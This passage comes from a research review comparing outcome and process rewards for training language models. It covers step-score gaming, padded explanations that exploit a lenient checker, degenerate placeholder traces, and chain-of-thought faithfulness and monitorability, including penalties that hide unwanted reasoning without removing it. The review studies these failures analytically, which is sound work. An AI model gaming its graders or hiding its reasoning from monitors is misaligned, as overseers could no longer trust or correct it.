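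It also can't separate good reasons from bad ones that earn the same total. If the solution with "2 days in a day" always earns full marks, the step rewards that fit the totals will treat that step as harmless. Step scores that measure how much a step changes the expected final reward have the same limitation. Jia and colleagues prove that such scores lead to the same best policy as the outcome reward, so they are a sound way to speed up learning, but they can't favour one of two solutions that earn the same outcome reward.

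### Paying only for well-derived answers

Lucky answers are fairly common outside simple arithmetic. In *PRIME*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) collected answers to 2,500 science, engineering and mathematics questions from a range of models. Human annotators found that 16.98% of the responses had a correct answer but a flawed derivation. In the paper's example, a model is asked for the area of a circle of radius 2. It uses the circumference formula, $2\pi r$, and gets $4\pi$, which is also the area.

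Responses that reach a correct answer through unsound reasoning don't refute Wen and colleagues' argument, since sound reasoning may still lead to correct answers more often. But an outcome reward reinforces every such response. Wang and colleagues instead gave a reward of 1 only if the answer was correct and a verifier judged the derivation sound, and 0 otherwise. This is stricter than Argos, which always gives a correct answer some reward.

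They trained two models, with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters, and compared this reward with one for correct answers alone. The language model GPT-OSS-120B was the verifier in both cases. The table gives the percentage accuracy on six of the seven tests and the average over all seven.

| Test | 8B, answer only | 8B, answer and derivation | 14B, answer only | 14B, answer and derivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
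| AIME 2024 | 21.04 | 29.64 | 28.85 | 37.14 |
| AIME 2025 | 18.65 | 22.40 | 21.61 | 30.73 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 37.18 | 45.45 | 45.17 | 50.66 |
| SuperGPQA (graduate subjects) | 26.91 | 31.00 | 41.26 | 31.60 |
| MATH-500 | 83.20 | 86.40 | 85.00 | 91.20 |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 64.90 | 66.12 | 68.86 | 69.61 |
| Average of seven | 37.12 | 41.70 | 43.15 | 47.07 |

Checking the derivation raised the 8B model's average from 37.12% to 41.70%, with gains on every test. The 14B model gained almost as much on average, despite losing 9.66 points on SuperGPQA. Wang and colleagues describe the improvements as consistent at both sizes and don't explain this loss. The loss weakens the case for robustness because SuperGPQA covers the widest range of subjects.

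This is still better evidence than most experiments in this area provide. The models started from the same point, trained on the same questions with the same verifier, and differed only in the content of the reward. The test questions came from other collections, and many were harder. But the comparison doesn't show whether the two versions were equally accurate on the training questions, so the one trained with the stricter reward may simply have learned more.

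The experiment also lacks an equivalent of the irrelevant-region control from the work on images. The stricter reward is given less often, which in itself changes training. A third version could have withheld the reward from the same share of correct answers at random. Random withholding would probably do harm, but without that comparison the experiment doesn't directly show that the verifier's judgements of the reasoning produced the gain.

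GPT-OSS-120B's judgements were correct only 45.92% of the time on a set of lucky answers from the researchers' own benchmark. This figure exaggerates the model's weakness, because the researchers had kept only responses on which its own eight verdicts disagreed. Even so, it must have accepted some flawed derivations during training. A partly reliable check can apparently still help, at least over the 300 training steps here. A longer run would give the model being trained more time to learn flawed reasoning that the verifier misses.

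### When the step score becomes the target

In *VeriGate* (2026), Agrawal, Liu and Huang studied what happens when training relies directly on a process reward model. They start from the problem that outcome reward provides no training signal when every response in a group is wrong, which is common on hard problems. If each response has a 2% chance of being correct, 72% of groups of 16 will contain no correct response. A model with 1.5 billion parameters got every response wrong on 45.6% of the MATH problems before training, and on 39.9% after one pass through the data.

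Step scores could supply the missing signal, since some failed solutions are better than others. The simplest reward is the product of a solution's step scores, which is how Lightman and colleagues combined them. When Agrawal and colleagues trained a model with this reward, the product rose rapidly while the share of correct answers stayed nearly flat. The model had learned to write what the process reward model scored highly. One high-scoring response works through a geometry problem in neatly numbered steps but reaches the wrong answer because of a basic error.

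These curves come from problems that the model had failed even after a round of ordinary training, so correctness was bound to stay low under any method. Scores from a second process reward model are clearer evidence of gaming. After training on the product, responses scored 0.51 with the reward model used in training but 0.03 with the second one. After training with VeriGate, they scored 0.20 and 0.14 respectively. Under both methods, the model answered fewer than 2% of these problems correctly.

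Lightman's experiment didn't expose this problem because ranking applies much weaker optimization pressure than training. A ranker's mistake matters only if a solution that exploits it is already among the candidates. Reinforcement learning makes such solutions more common each time they earn reward, so a flaw that affects few solutions at first can eventually affect most of them.

VeriGate limits the damage by giving the answer check priority. If a group contains both correct and wrong answers, training uses the outcome reward alone. If every answer is wrong, it turns to the step scores. (If every answer is right, it uses neither.) Each step then gets credit for its own score and those of all later steps in the same response:

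$$c_{i,j} = \sum_{k=j}^{S_i} r_{i,k}, \qquad A_{i,j} = \frac{c_{i,j}-\bar c}{\sigma(c)}$$

Here $r_{i,k}$ is the score of step $k$ in response $i$, which has $S_i$ steps, and $\bar c$ and $\sigma(c)$ are the mean and spread of $c$ over all steps in the group.

Suppose two failed solutions have step scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.3, 0.2, 0.1. Adding each step's score to the scores of the steps after it gives 1.8, 0.9, 0.1 for the first solution and 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 for the second. The mean of all six sums is 0.63. Training makes the first two steps of the first solution more likely (their normalised advantages are about +2.0 and +0.4) and its faulty last step less likely (−0.9). Argos and PRIME would give neither solution any reward.

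The table shows results for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, in percent. Dr. GRPO is a corrected version of the standard algorithm, GRPO.

| Training signal | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AMC | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only (GRPO) | 71.1 | 39.8 | 15.1 | 24.8 |
| Outcome only (Dr. GRPO) | 71.8 | 44.4 | 15.7 | 26.6 |
| Product of step scores | 31.2 | 14.2 | 3.6 | 10.0 |
| Product of step scores, with gate | 71.0 | 39.6 | 25.3 | 26.7 |
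| VeriGate without gate | 67.7 | 34.0 | 7.2 | 21.7 |
| VeriGate | 72.1 | 41.6 | 27.7 | 27.8 |

Training only on the product of the step scores more than halved accuracy on GSM8K compared with outcome reward. Adding the gate restored almost all of the lost accuracy, which suggests that giving the answer check priority matters more than how the step scores are combined. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the product lowered the average only from 42.0 to 40.9, so gaming doesn't always do as much harm.

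VeriGate improves on outcome reward by less than the paper's headline gains of about 20% and 12% suggest. Those figures are averages of relative improvements, so a rise from 15.1% to 27.7% on AMC counts as an 84% gain. In percentage points, the average gain is 3.0 for the small model and 1.6 for the larger one. Dr. GRPO, which uses no step scores, achieves more than half of VeriGate's gain on the small model and beats VeriGate on MATH-500.

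Agrawal and colleagues also prove that a trick does not affect VeriGate if it raises or rescales all the sums in a group in the same way, because only comparisons within the group matter. But a new trick usually appears in a few responses first. Those responses score above the rest of their group, so training spreads the trick until every response has it. Longer solutions also have an advantage, since each extra step with a positive score adds to the credit of the steps before it.

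Another difficulty is that the gate uses the process reward model only for problems the solver can't yet do. In the researchers' own comparison, the model's scores matched correctness reasonably well on MATH-500 but much less well on harder collections, where many correct solutions got low scores. VeriGate therefore relies on the step scores where they are least trustworthy, although it switches to the answer check as soon as one response succeeds.

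Another approach is to keep improving the verifier as the solver improves. DeepSeek returned to grading reasoning in late 2025 and took this approach in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025). Its system writes proofs, which can't be graded by comparing a final number with an answer key. DeepSeek trained a verifier to find faults in the proofs and added a second check on whether those faults were real. It then alternated between improving the verifier and using it to train the proof-writing model. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) proposes removing the learned judge where a program can check each step, because a process reward model brings back opportunities for gaming that exact answer checks had removed.

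## Chess, arithmetic and games: claims a program can check

A model trained against a learned step grader can learn to write whatever the grader overrates. In chess, arithmetic and some puzzles, a program can check each claim or move instead. These settings are therefore a fairer test of whether rewarding sound reasoning makes behaviour more robust, because a poor grader is unlikely to explain a negative result.

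### How an engine marks a chess trace

Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, trained language models to find the best move in a chess position, using a method they call verifiable process supervision. They first turned existing analyses of 10,000 positions by Stockfish, a very strong chess engine, into reasoning traces with a fixed layout, to teach the model to put its claims where a program can find them.

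Each trace works through three candidate moves. In the published example, the first candidate is a rook taking a pawn on f4. The trace includes the captured piece and its square, a likely continuation, Black's advantage (3.20 pawns) and Black's chance of winning (87.03%). It ends with the move that has the highest chance of winning. Supervised fine-tuning on these traces taught the models the layout but not much chess, since they then found the best move only about 21% of the time.

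The next stage was reinforcement learning on 50,000 puzzles from the chess site Lichess. Simple pattern matching extracts the claims from each trace, and a program gives the trace up to seven scores between 0 and 1. Six cover captures, checks, forced mates, the advantage in pawns, the chance of winning and the continuation. The seventh, consistency, measures whether the model chose the move rated highest in its own trace.

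The rules of chess settle whether a move captures a piece or gives check. For the chance of winning, the program compares the claim with Stockfish's estimate, so a "correct" claim is one that agrees with a very strong player. If the two differ by $d$ percentage points, the score is

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } d \le 0.1 \\ 1-\dfrac{d-0.1}{9.9} & \text{if } 0.1 < d \le 10 \\ 0 & \text{if } d > 10 \end{cases}$$

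A model that claims 82% when the engine gives 87% earns about 0.5. The total reward is

$$R = R_{\text{format}} + R_{\text{move}} + \sum_k w_k r_k$$

where $r_k$ is the score for claim type $k$ and $w_k$ is its weight. $R_{\text{move}}$ is the chance of winning after the chosen move, as estimated by a small neural network trained on chess. One learned grader therefore remains, but it grades the move and not the reasoning.

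Some claims are much harder to get right than others, so the weights change during training. For each type, the method keeps a running average $\mu_k$ of recent scores and shifts weight towards the types with most room to improve:

$$\mu_k \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,\mu_k + \alpha\,\bar r_k, \qquad w_k = \frac{e^{(1-\mu_k)/T}}{\sum_j e^{(1-\mu_j)/T}}$$

Here $\bar r_k$ is the average score in the latest batch, $\alpha$ sets how quickly the running average changes, and a lower $T$ concentrates the weight more. With $T = 1$ and three claim types averaging 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the weights are 0.21, 0.32 and 0.47. A minimum weight stops any type from dropping out. In training, the model soon learned to recognise checks, and their weight fell to the minimum of 0.05, while the weight on continuations rose to 0.24. (The paper lists $T = 1$, but no weight could then be more than 2.7 times another, so these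 figures probably come from a lower setting.)

The researchers ran the engine in advance, so checking the claims lengthened each training step by only about 3%. They also tried using a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to grade the reasoning. The model trained this way tended to think out loud, and two other language models rated its traces lower than those from the program-checked version.

### Equal accuracy, unequal reasoning

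The table compares results on held-out puzzles at three stages of training. Both models have 8 billion parameters. Win-rate error is the average gap between the claimed chance of winning and the engine's, so 0.452 means a gap of about 45 percentage points.

| Model | Training | Best move found | Win-rate error | Captures described correctly | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | fine-tuning only | 0.212 | 0.310 | 0.399 | 0.961 |
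| Qwen3-8B | then outcome reward | 0.534 | 0.452 | 0.215 | 0.721 |
| Qwen3-8B | then process reward | 0.536 | 0.218 | 0.615 | 0.978 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | fine-tuning only | 0.215 | 0.346 | 0.463 | 0.978 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | then outcome reward | 0.541 | 0.732 | 0.120 | 0.312 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | then process reward | 0.545 | 0.286 | 0.523 | 0.985 |

The two rewards produced almost equal accuracy but very different reasoning. Part of the difference comes from omissions, because a missing win rate counts as an error of 100 points. With the smaller Qwen3-4B, outcome training gave a win-rate error of 1.0 and a consistency of 0.0, the scores that would be expected if the model had stopped stating win rates. Kim and colleagues write that nearly 70% of the Llama model's moves contradict its own analysis, but some of those traces may contain no analysis. Other traces contain false analysis.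 In several published traces, an outcome-trained model gives check and wrongly states that it has a forced mate in ten moves.

The process-trained model's better reasoning also seems to affect which move it chooses. The researchers edited the traces so that a different move had the highest win rate, then let the model finish. The final move changed in 93.6% of positions after process training, compared with 41.5% after outcome training. This is good evidence for condition 3, that the checked reasoning produces the answer, though the consistency score had directly rewarded the model for following its own win rates.

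So conditions 2 and 3 hold unusually well in chess, yet accuracy on familiar puzzles is the same. Only a test under distribution shift could show whether the better reasoning makes the moves more reliable. The main tests don't include such a shift, because the held-out puzzles come from the same collection as the training puzzles. The closest they come is a test with reworded instructions.

| Instructions | Outcome reward | Process reward |
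|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.518 | 0.542 |
| Without reminders of the rules | 0.504 | 0.522 |
| Free-form reasoning allowed | 0.477 | 0.494 |

In Kim and colleagues' figures, the process-trained model loses slightly more accuracy than the model it is compared with (0.020 against 0.014 in the second row and 0.048 against 0.041 in the third), although they write that it loses less. The process-trained model stays more accurate throughout, but its lead shrinks.

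They found the same pattern in grade-school mathematics. On GSM8K, a model with 0.6 billion parameters answered 76.0% of problems correctly after outcome training and 76.3% after process training. The share of correct arithmetic steps was 65.8% after outcome training and 90.5% after process training, and the final answer matched the trace's conclusion in 62.1% and 88.9% of cases. After outcome training, at least 13.9% of the final answers were therefore correct but didn't match the trace's conclusion. Again, the test problems were of the familiar kind.

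A suitable test could use harder problems of the same kind, such as chess puzzles that need longer calculation. It could also use new tasks, such as a different game or a shopping website, or situations where a shortcut learned in training stops working, such as chess positions where the tempting check loses. The hypothesis is most directly about shortcuts that stop working. A model can fail on harder problems or new tasks because it lacks the ability, even if all its reasons in training were good.

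### Longer arithmetic problems

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, tested harder problems of the same kind. They trained a small model (100 million parameters) from scratch, using only computer-generated word problems, so they knew exactly what its training data contained. Initial training covered problems with 2 to 10 arithmetic operations, and reinforcement learning covered 11 to 14. The hardest test problems had 15 to 20 operations. Before reinforcement learning, the model solved almost none of these, even with 128 attempts at each.

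Every problem has an underlying graph of quantities and the operations that connect them. In one problem, a city has three public high schools, the same number of elementary schools and two medical schools. The solution has to define each quantity and add them to get eight. A program converts the model's written solution into a graph and compares it with the correct one. A step passes if it defines the right quantity, calculates it from the right inputs and gets the right value. A solution that reached eight by multiplying four by two would fail the step that calculates the total.

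The process score $R_{\text{steps}}$ is the share of required steps that pass. The researchers combined it with the outcome reward $R_{\text{answer}}$ in two ways. The mixed reward is a weighted average:

$$R = \alpha R_{\text{answer}} + (1-\alpha) R_{\text{steps}}$$

The strict reward pays for a correct answer only if every step passes:

$$R = \begin{cases} R_{\text{answer}} & \text{if } R_{\text{steps}} = 1 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

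With $\alpha = 0.2$, which gave the best balance among the mixtures, three solutions to a ten-step problem would earn:

| Solution | Steps right | Outcome reward | Mixed reward | Strict reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, correct answer | 10 | 1 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Mostly flawed, correct answer | 4 | 1 | 0.52 | 0 |
| One slip, wrong answer | 9 | 0 | 0.72 | 0 |

The mixed reward scores the careful solution with one slip above the lucky one. That ordering is impossible under Argos's gate, but it makes sense when the checker is exact. The strict reward applies PRIME's rule, but uses a program instead of a language model to judge derivations.

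Adding the process score raised the share of longer problems solved at the first attempt by 4 to 5%, and the strict reward also brought substantial gains. This is direct evidence that rewarding sound steps can help on problems longer than any in training. However, the test counts a solution as correct only if the answer and every step pass, so some of the gain may come from how the model writes its steps rather than from more correct answers. The checker also fails valid solutions that don't take the expected route, so the process reward partly trains the model to follow that route.

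The choice of training problems seems to have mattered at least as much. Reinforcement learning on problems of 11 to 14 operations, just beyond what the model could already do reliably, raised the share of harder problems it could solve within 128 attempts by up to 42%. Training on much easier or much harder problems brought little or no such gain. Zhang and colleagues also changed the story settings, for example from zoos to schools, but didn't compare how models trained with different rewards handled the change.

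Rewards for reasoning still need to be combined with rewards for correct answers. In *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning*, Xu, Pei and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer HotpotQA questions using searches. Rewarding it only for finding the annotated evidence gave 47.3% accuracy, barely more than the 46.8% it had without reinforcement learning. Rewarding only correct answers gave 57.7%, and rewarding both gave 61.4%. A version that replaced the annotations with simple rules, such as checking that a quoted passage appears in the source, reached 60.2%. They trained a separate model for each subject and never tested one on another's tasks, so these gains provide little evidence about robustness.

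### From games to other tasks

Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning*, asked whether training on checkable games would help with quite different tasks. They used three games, each with a program that knows good moves:

- **Sokoban:** the player pushes boxes onto targets. The program searches for the shortest solutions and accepts any move that begins one.
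- **Sudoku:** the program knows the solution and prefers correct entries in the cells with the fewest remaining possibilities.
- **Minesweeper:** the program lists every arrangement of mines that fits the visible numbers. It prefers moves that are certainly right and otherwise the cell least likely to hold a mine.

A preferred move earns a reward of 1, any other legal move usually earns 0, and an illegal move earns −1. In Sudoku, a wrong digit also earns −1. At each position, the model proposes four moves, and training compares their rewards. The game then continues from one of the best moves, which leads the model to promising positions it might not have reached by itself.

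The program rewards each step without checking the reasoning, so a model that wrote nonsense before every good move would receive the full reward. This process reward is relevant to the hypothesis only to the extent that good moves at every stage require good reasons.

The researchers compared this with an outcome reward for winning and with VinePPO, which estimates the value of a position by letting the model play on from it several times. The table shows the percentage of games Qwen3-4B won after training on each game separately.

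| Game | Before training | Outcome reward | VinePPO | Move-by-move reward | The program itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 5.2 | 12.2 | 6.8 | 28.4 | 100.0 |
| Sudoku | 0.0 | 29.0 | 0.0 | 80.6 | 100.0 |
| Minesweeper | 0.2 | 4.2 | 3.0 | 32.6 | 78.6 |

For the transfer test, the researchers trained an earlier version of the model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on mathematics alone or on mathematics plus all three games. Training on the games used either the outcome reward or the move-by-move reward. None of the test tasks appeared in training.

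| Test | Mathematics only | With games, outcome reward | With games, move-by-move reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 19.1 | 17.7 | 22.5 |
| BBH (varied reasoning) | 43.7 | 54.2 | 58.1 |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 57.6 | 58.9 | 57.0 |
| Average of seven reasoning tests | 49.3 | 51.3 | 52.8 |
| ALFWorld (household tasks in text) | 11.6 | 11.0 | 16.1 |
| WebShop (online shopping), partial credit | 21.8 | 32.8 | 42.0 |
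| WebShop, fully correct | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.3 |

The move-by-move reward beat the outcome reward by an average of 1.4 points across the reasoning tests, with most of the gain coming from AIME and BBH. Its lead was larger on the household and shopping tasks, but the best model still failed more than four fifths of the household tasks and almost never bought exactly the right item.

This is real evidence of transfer to new tasks, but it has weaknesses. The researchers report only one trained model per method, so the spread they give comes from repeated tests, not repeated training. They matched the number of responses only at the start of each game and did not match total computation. The move-by-move version also probably learned much more about the games, which could explain its lead on other tasks whether or not its reasoning improved.

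To see how much the program's accuracy mattered, Yuan and colleagues flipped some of the Sokoban labels, so that preferred moves earned 0 and other legal moves earned 1. With 20% flipped, the share of games won fell from 28.4% to 14.6%. With 40% flipped, it was 16.8%, slightly above the result for outcome reward, although labels that unreliable carry little information. The penalty for illegal moves stayed intact, which may account for some of the remaining benefit. For a simplified version of the method, they also prove that the error in the average training update is at most proportional to the share of wrong labels. This bound doesn't predict final performance, which was slightly better with 40% of labels flipped than with 20%. They didn't try a model trained on flipped labels on the shopping and household tasks. That test, the counterpart of the irrelevant-region control for image models,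 would have shown whether the transfer depended on rewarding the right moves.

The last experiment used τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for which no program can determine the best action. Instead, a stronger language model that could see the hidden scoring criteria supplied reference actions. On new airline tasks, the model trained this way succeeded 46.4% of the time, compared with 34.8% after outcome training. On new retail tasks, it succeeded 55.3% of the time, compared with 43.4%.

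The telecoms tasks are more interesting because neither model had trained on that industry. Outcome training lowered success from 20.2% to 13.5%, while action-by-action training raised it to 22.5%. But the untrained model was the most consistent, solving 7.0% of the tasks in all three attempts, compared with 4.4% and 0% after the two kinds of training. Process reward seems to have prevented most of the damage that narrow training did elsewhere, as in the Argos counting experiment. But here the model was also learning from a stronger model with privileged information, so the gain may come from better teaching.

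### An exact check on cited reasons

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that checks a model's reasons, whereas the game programs check moves. The models explain why a set of access rules allows or blocks a request, such as an AI agent's attempt to use a tool. Each request has ten features, including the tool, the user's role and the destination, which gives 124,416 possible requests. The program can therefore work out exactly which features determine a decision, by holding those features fixed and trying every combination of the others to see whether the decision ever changes.

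The reward combines precision $P$, the share of cited features that matter, with recall $C$, the share of a sufficient reason that the explanation covers:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PC}{P+C}$$

Suppose three features decide a case. An explanation scores 1 if it cites exactly those three. If it also cites five irrelevant features, its precision is 0.375 and its recall is 1, so it scores 0.55.

The researchers tested the models on four sets of rules that they had kept out of training. The average score was 0.731 before reinforcement learning, 0.871 after training with the exact check and 0.714 after training with outcome reward. Nearly every response already stated the right decision, so in 137 of 150 steps all the responses in each group received the same reward, and the model learned almost nothing from outcome reward. Condition 1 rarely holds so completely. The improvement in reasons carried over to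 new rules, but because the decisions were already right, the experiment doesn't show that behaviour became more robust, only that explanations did.

Arunkumar and colleagues then weakened the check in seven ways, trained against each version and recorded the true score. One version rewarded explanations that covered enough features but didn't penalise irrelevant ones. The model learned to pad its explanations, citing an average of 7.5 features by the end of one run and 8.6 by the end of another. In the run that ended at 7.5, its reward reached 0.940 while its true score fell to 0.667. Random errors in 5% of feature labels did little harm (0.821), but errors in 15% lowered the score below its starting point. Removing one rule from the rule set used for checking did no harm, nor did using a language model to extract the cited features.

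The effect of a check depended on whether it ranked explanations correctly, because training compares responses within a group. For the same amount of misranking, checks that overrated explanations did more than twice as much harm as checks that underrated them. When the researchers repeated the work with other software and models, the effects mostly went in the same direction but varied widely in size. The loss from padding, for example, was 0.218 in the original experiments and between 0.017 and 0.096 in the repeats.

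The last test used rule sets adapted from real public ones. Models trained with the exact check scored 0.740 and 0.745, compared with 0.728 before reinforcement learning, a difference that chance could explain. The padding model scored highest, at 0.779, on the same formula that had exposed padding in training, because citing nearly every feature happened to work well on these rules.

### When a shortcut stops working

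| Study | What the program checks | Harder problems | New tasks or rules | Broken shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | claims in the trace | not tested | only reworded instructions: no benefit to robustness | not tested |
| Zhang and colleagues | steps of the solution | 4 to 5% gain | not tested with process reward | not tested |
| Yuan and colleagues | moves | not tested separately | gains on most tests | not tested |
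| Arunkumar and colleagues | cited reasons | not tested | better reasons on similar rules, no clear gain on real ones | not tested |
| Helff and colleagues | the submitted rule | not tested in training | not tested | renaming check prevents the shortcut |

Only the train puzzles described earlier test what happens when a shortcut stops working. They rename the trains, so a list of names fails. Harder problems can also lead models to take shortcuts. Across all the models that Helff and colleagues examined, 40 lists appeared in the ten easier levels of the puzzles and 458 in the ten harder ones. Some lists were disguised, as when GPT-5 wrote what looked like a general rule about the cars a train carries but named particular cars one after another. Renaming the cars immediately exposes this kind of list, which a reader might miss.

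However, the renaming check applies to the rule the model submits, not the reasoning behind it, so it amounts to a better outcome reward. None of these studies compares a reward for reasoning with an outcome reward when a shortcut stops working, as the experiments on image models did with shifted answer frequencies.

Chess would suit such a comparison. The outcome-trained models' habit of giving check and announcing mate probably earns reward in puzzles, where forcing moves are often best. A researcher could take the two versions of Qwen3-8B that found the best move 53.4% and 53.6% of the time and test them on positions where giving check loses.

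## Whether the written reasoning produces the answer

A process reward scores the written reasoning, so it can shape behaviour as intended only if that reasoning helps produce the answer (condition 3). This condition held well for the process-trained chess model, which usually changed its move when researchers edited its trace, but not for the outcome-trained model.

The essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* (CoT is short for chain of thought, another name for the trace) explains how Turpin and colleagues ruled out a simple chain from question to trace to answer in 2023. They compared sets of similar prompts that differed in a biasing feature. The feature changed the models' answers, but none of the traces mentioned it. It was therefore affecting the answers by a route that bypassed the stated reasoning, as the handle's colour does in policy C.

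### Cutting the trace short

One way to find out how much an answer depends on the trace is to interrupt it. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, keep only the first $k$ tokens of a trace, make the model answer immediately, and record the probability $p_k$ of the answer it originally gave. With the whole trace of $T$ tokens, this probability is $p_T$. The causal importance of reasoning (CIR) is the average difference between the two:

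$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}(p_k, p_T), \qquad \text{JS}(a,b) = H\!\left(\frac{a+b}{2}\right) - \frac{H(a)+H(b)}{2}$$

Here $H(p) = -p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p)$, the uncertainty of a yes-or-no event with probability $p$. JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the two probabilities are equal and at most 1 when the logarithms are base 2.

Suppose a model answers two multiple-choice questions, and we cut each reasoning trace at only four points. The table gives the probability of the final answer at each cut.

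| Share of the trace kept | First question | Second question |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| 75% | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| 100% | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **Causal importance** | **0.26** | **0.003** |

On the first question, the model is guessing until late in the trace, so the divergences are 0.42, 0.42, 0.21 and 0. On the second, it has nearly settled on its answer within the first quarter, and the rest of the text hardly affects it. Because the measure is an average over positions, a trace scores lower if the model reaches the answer halfway through and then checks it than if it reaches the answer in the last line, even if both traces were equally necessary.

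The second measure, sufficiency of reasoning (SR), tests whether someone else could reach the answer by following the trace. Yu and colleagues delete the answer from the trace and give the rest to another model, GPT-4o-mini, once with the question and once without. The trace scores 1 if GPT-4o-mini reaches the same answer both times and 0 otherwise. For example, a trace might say "rotate the grid, then remove the first row". GPT-4o-mini can carry this out when it has the question, but otherwise it has no grid to rotate, so the trace scores 0. A trace that writes out the grid after each operation would score 1.

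Sufficiency is a lenient test, as Yu and colleagues point out, because a trace can pass with steps missing. It also doesn't test whether the steps are correct. GPT-4o-mini is instructed to follow the trace exactly and use no outside knowledge, so a trace with a mistake can lead to the same wrong answer twice and still score 1.

### Training on forty tasks

Yu and colleagues used outcome reward to train the 3-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-3B on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of puzzles and exercises that a program can mark, with 20,000 examples of each task. Causal importance fell on 19 tasks and sufficiency fell on 17. By the end, causal importance was below 0.1 on 18 tasks, which means that on those tasks the model's answer was largely fixed before it began to reason.

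Fewer than half the tasks got worse on either measure, so outcome reward doesn't generally separate the trace from the answer, but it doesn't reliably connect them either. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. Where accuracy improved by less, sufficiency fell on 63% of the tasks. The threshold isn't exact. In a separate experiment on the hardest level of the MATH problems, accuracy rose by only 45 points (from 11% to 56%), yet causal importance rose from 0.23 to 0.51 and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42.

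The traces that deteriorated are easy to recognise. On a matrix manipulation task, the model learned to outline the required operations without carrying them out. In an extreme case, a model of similar size, Llama 3.2-3B, was trained on futoshiki, a number-placing puzzle. By the end of training, its entire trace was "reasoning process here", the placeholder from its instructions.

If a model doesn't need its written reasoning, it should learn just as well without it. Yu and colleagues tested this by retraining the model on the same tasks but making it answer directly. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, the version that answered directly was on average about 5 points more accurate. On tasks where either measure had ended high, the version that reasoned was 18 points more accurate.

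This is a serious problem for process rewards on the first group of tasks. A verifier could have graded those traces, and the model could have learned to write better ones, without changing how it chose its answers. Measuring accuracy wouldn't reveal this, since accuracy rose on many of these tasks anyway.

### Two remedies

The first remedy is a little supervised fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning. Yu and colleagues chose eight tasks on which both measures had ended near zero and asked a stronger model, OpenAI's o3-mini, to explain each solution as if to a student. They fine-tuned the small model on these traces, but not on the answers that followed them, and then trained it on outcome reward as before.

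Without the extra stage, causal importance ended at about 0.05 and sufficiency below 0.1. With only two or eight example traces, causal importance ended between 0.18 and 0.28 and sufficiency between 0.45 and 0.5. With 512 examples, they reached about 0.4 and 0.75. Accuracy also rose, from about 30% without examples to between 50% and 63% with larger numbers of examples. Some of that gain presumably comes from learning better methods from o3-mini, which could raise accuracy even if the model didn't rely more on its written reasoning.

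The second remedy needs no expert traces. It adds one of the two measures to the reward:

$$R = R_{\text{answer}} + \alpha\,\text{SR} \qquad \text{or} \qquad R = R_{\text{answer}} + \beta\,\text{CIR}$$

A weight of 1 worked best in both cases. Rewarding either measure generally raised the other too, while accuracy stayed about the same as under outcome reward alone. The stable accuracy is a little surprising for sufficiency, because with a weight of 1 a wrong answer with a sufficient trace earns as much reward as a correct answer with an insufficient one. Argos's gate prevents wrong answers from matching correct ones in this way.

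Either measure could improve without better reasoning. A model could raise its sufficiency by copying the question into its trace, so Yu and colleagues also scored the traces after deleting any paraphrase of the question, and the improvement remained. A model could also raise its causal importance by getting worse at answering when interrupted. This probably isn't the main explanation, since the traces also came to contain more concrete steps and calculations.

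So developers can train for condition 3. But making the answers depend more on the trace did not by itself make them more accurate, and Yu and colleagues didn't test whether it made them more robust to a distribution shift.

Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a related reward for traces that are informative about the model's own output. This reward made traces more relevant to the final answer, even in models whose traces nobody had deliberately degraded. Like Yu and colleagues' rewards, it strengthens the link between trace and answer without requiring the trace to look good to a judge. Penalising unwanted reasoning, by contrast, can remove that reasoning from the trace without removing the behaviour. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises developers in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) to avoid, where they can,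 training traces to "look nice".

### Larger models and harder questions

Yu and colleagues trained only small models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. The smallest ended with low scores on most tasks. The largest ended with higher sufficiency on more tasks, though its causal importance was still near zero on some. One could reasonably hope that the problem disappears in larger models.

Work on much larger models suggests that whether the written reasoning produces the answer depends on how hard the question is for the model. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and OpenAI's GPT-OSS (120 billion). They interrupted reasoning traces and forced an answer, as Yu and colleagues did. They also trained probes, small classifiers that predict the final answer from the model's internal activity, and had another language model read the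 trace so far and report whether it had indicated an answer.

On MMLU, whose exam questions mostly require recall, the probes and forced answers were highly accurate from the start of the trace, long before the reader could tell what the answer would be. Boppana and colleagues call this performative reasoning. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved together.

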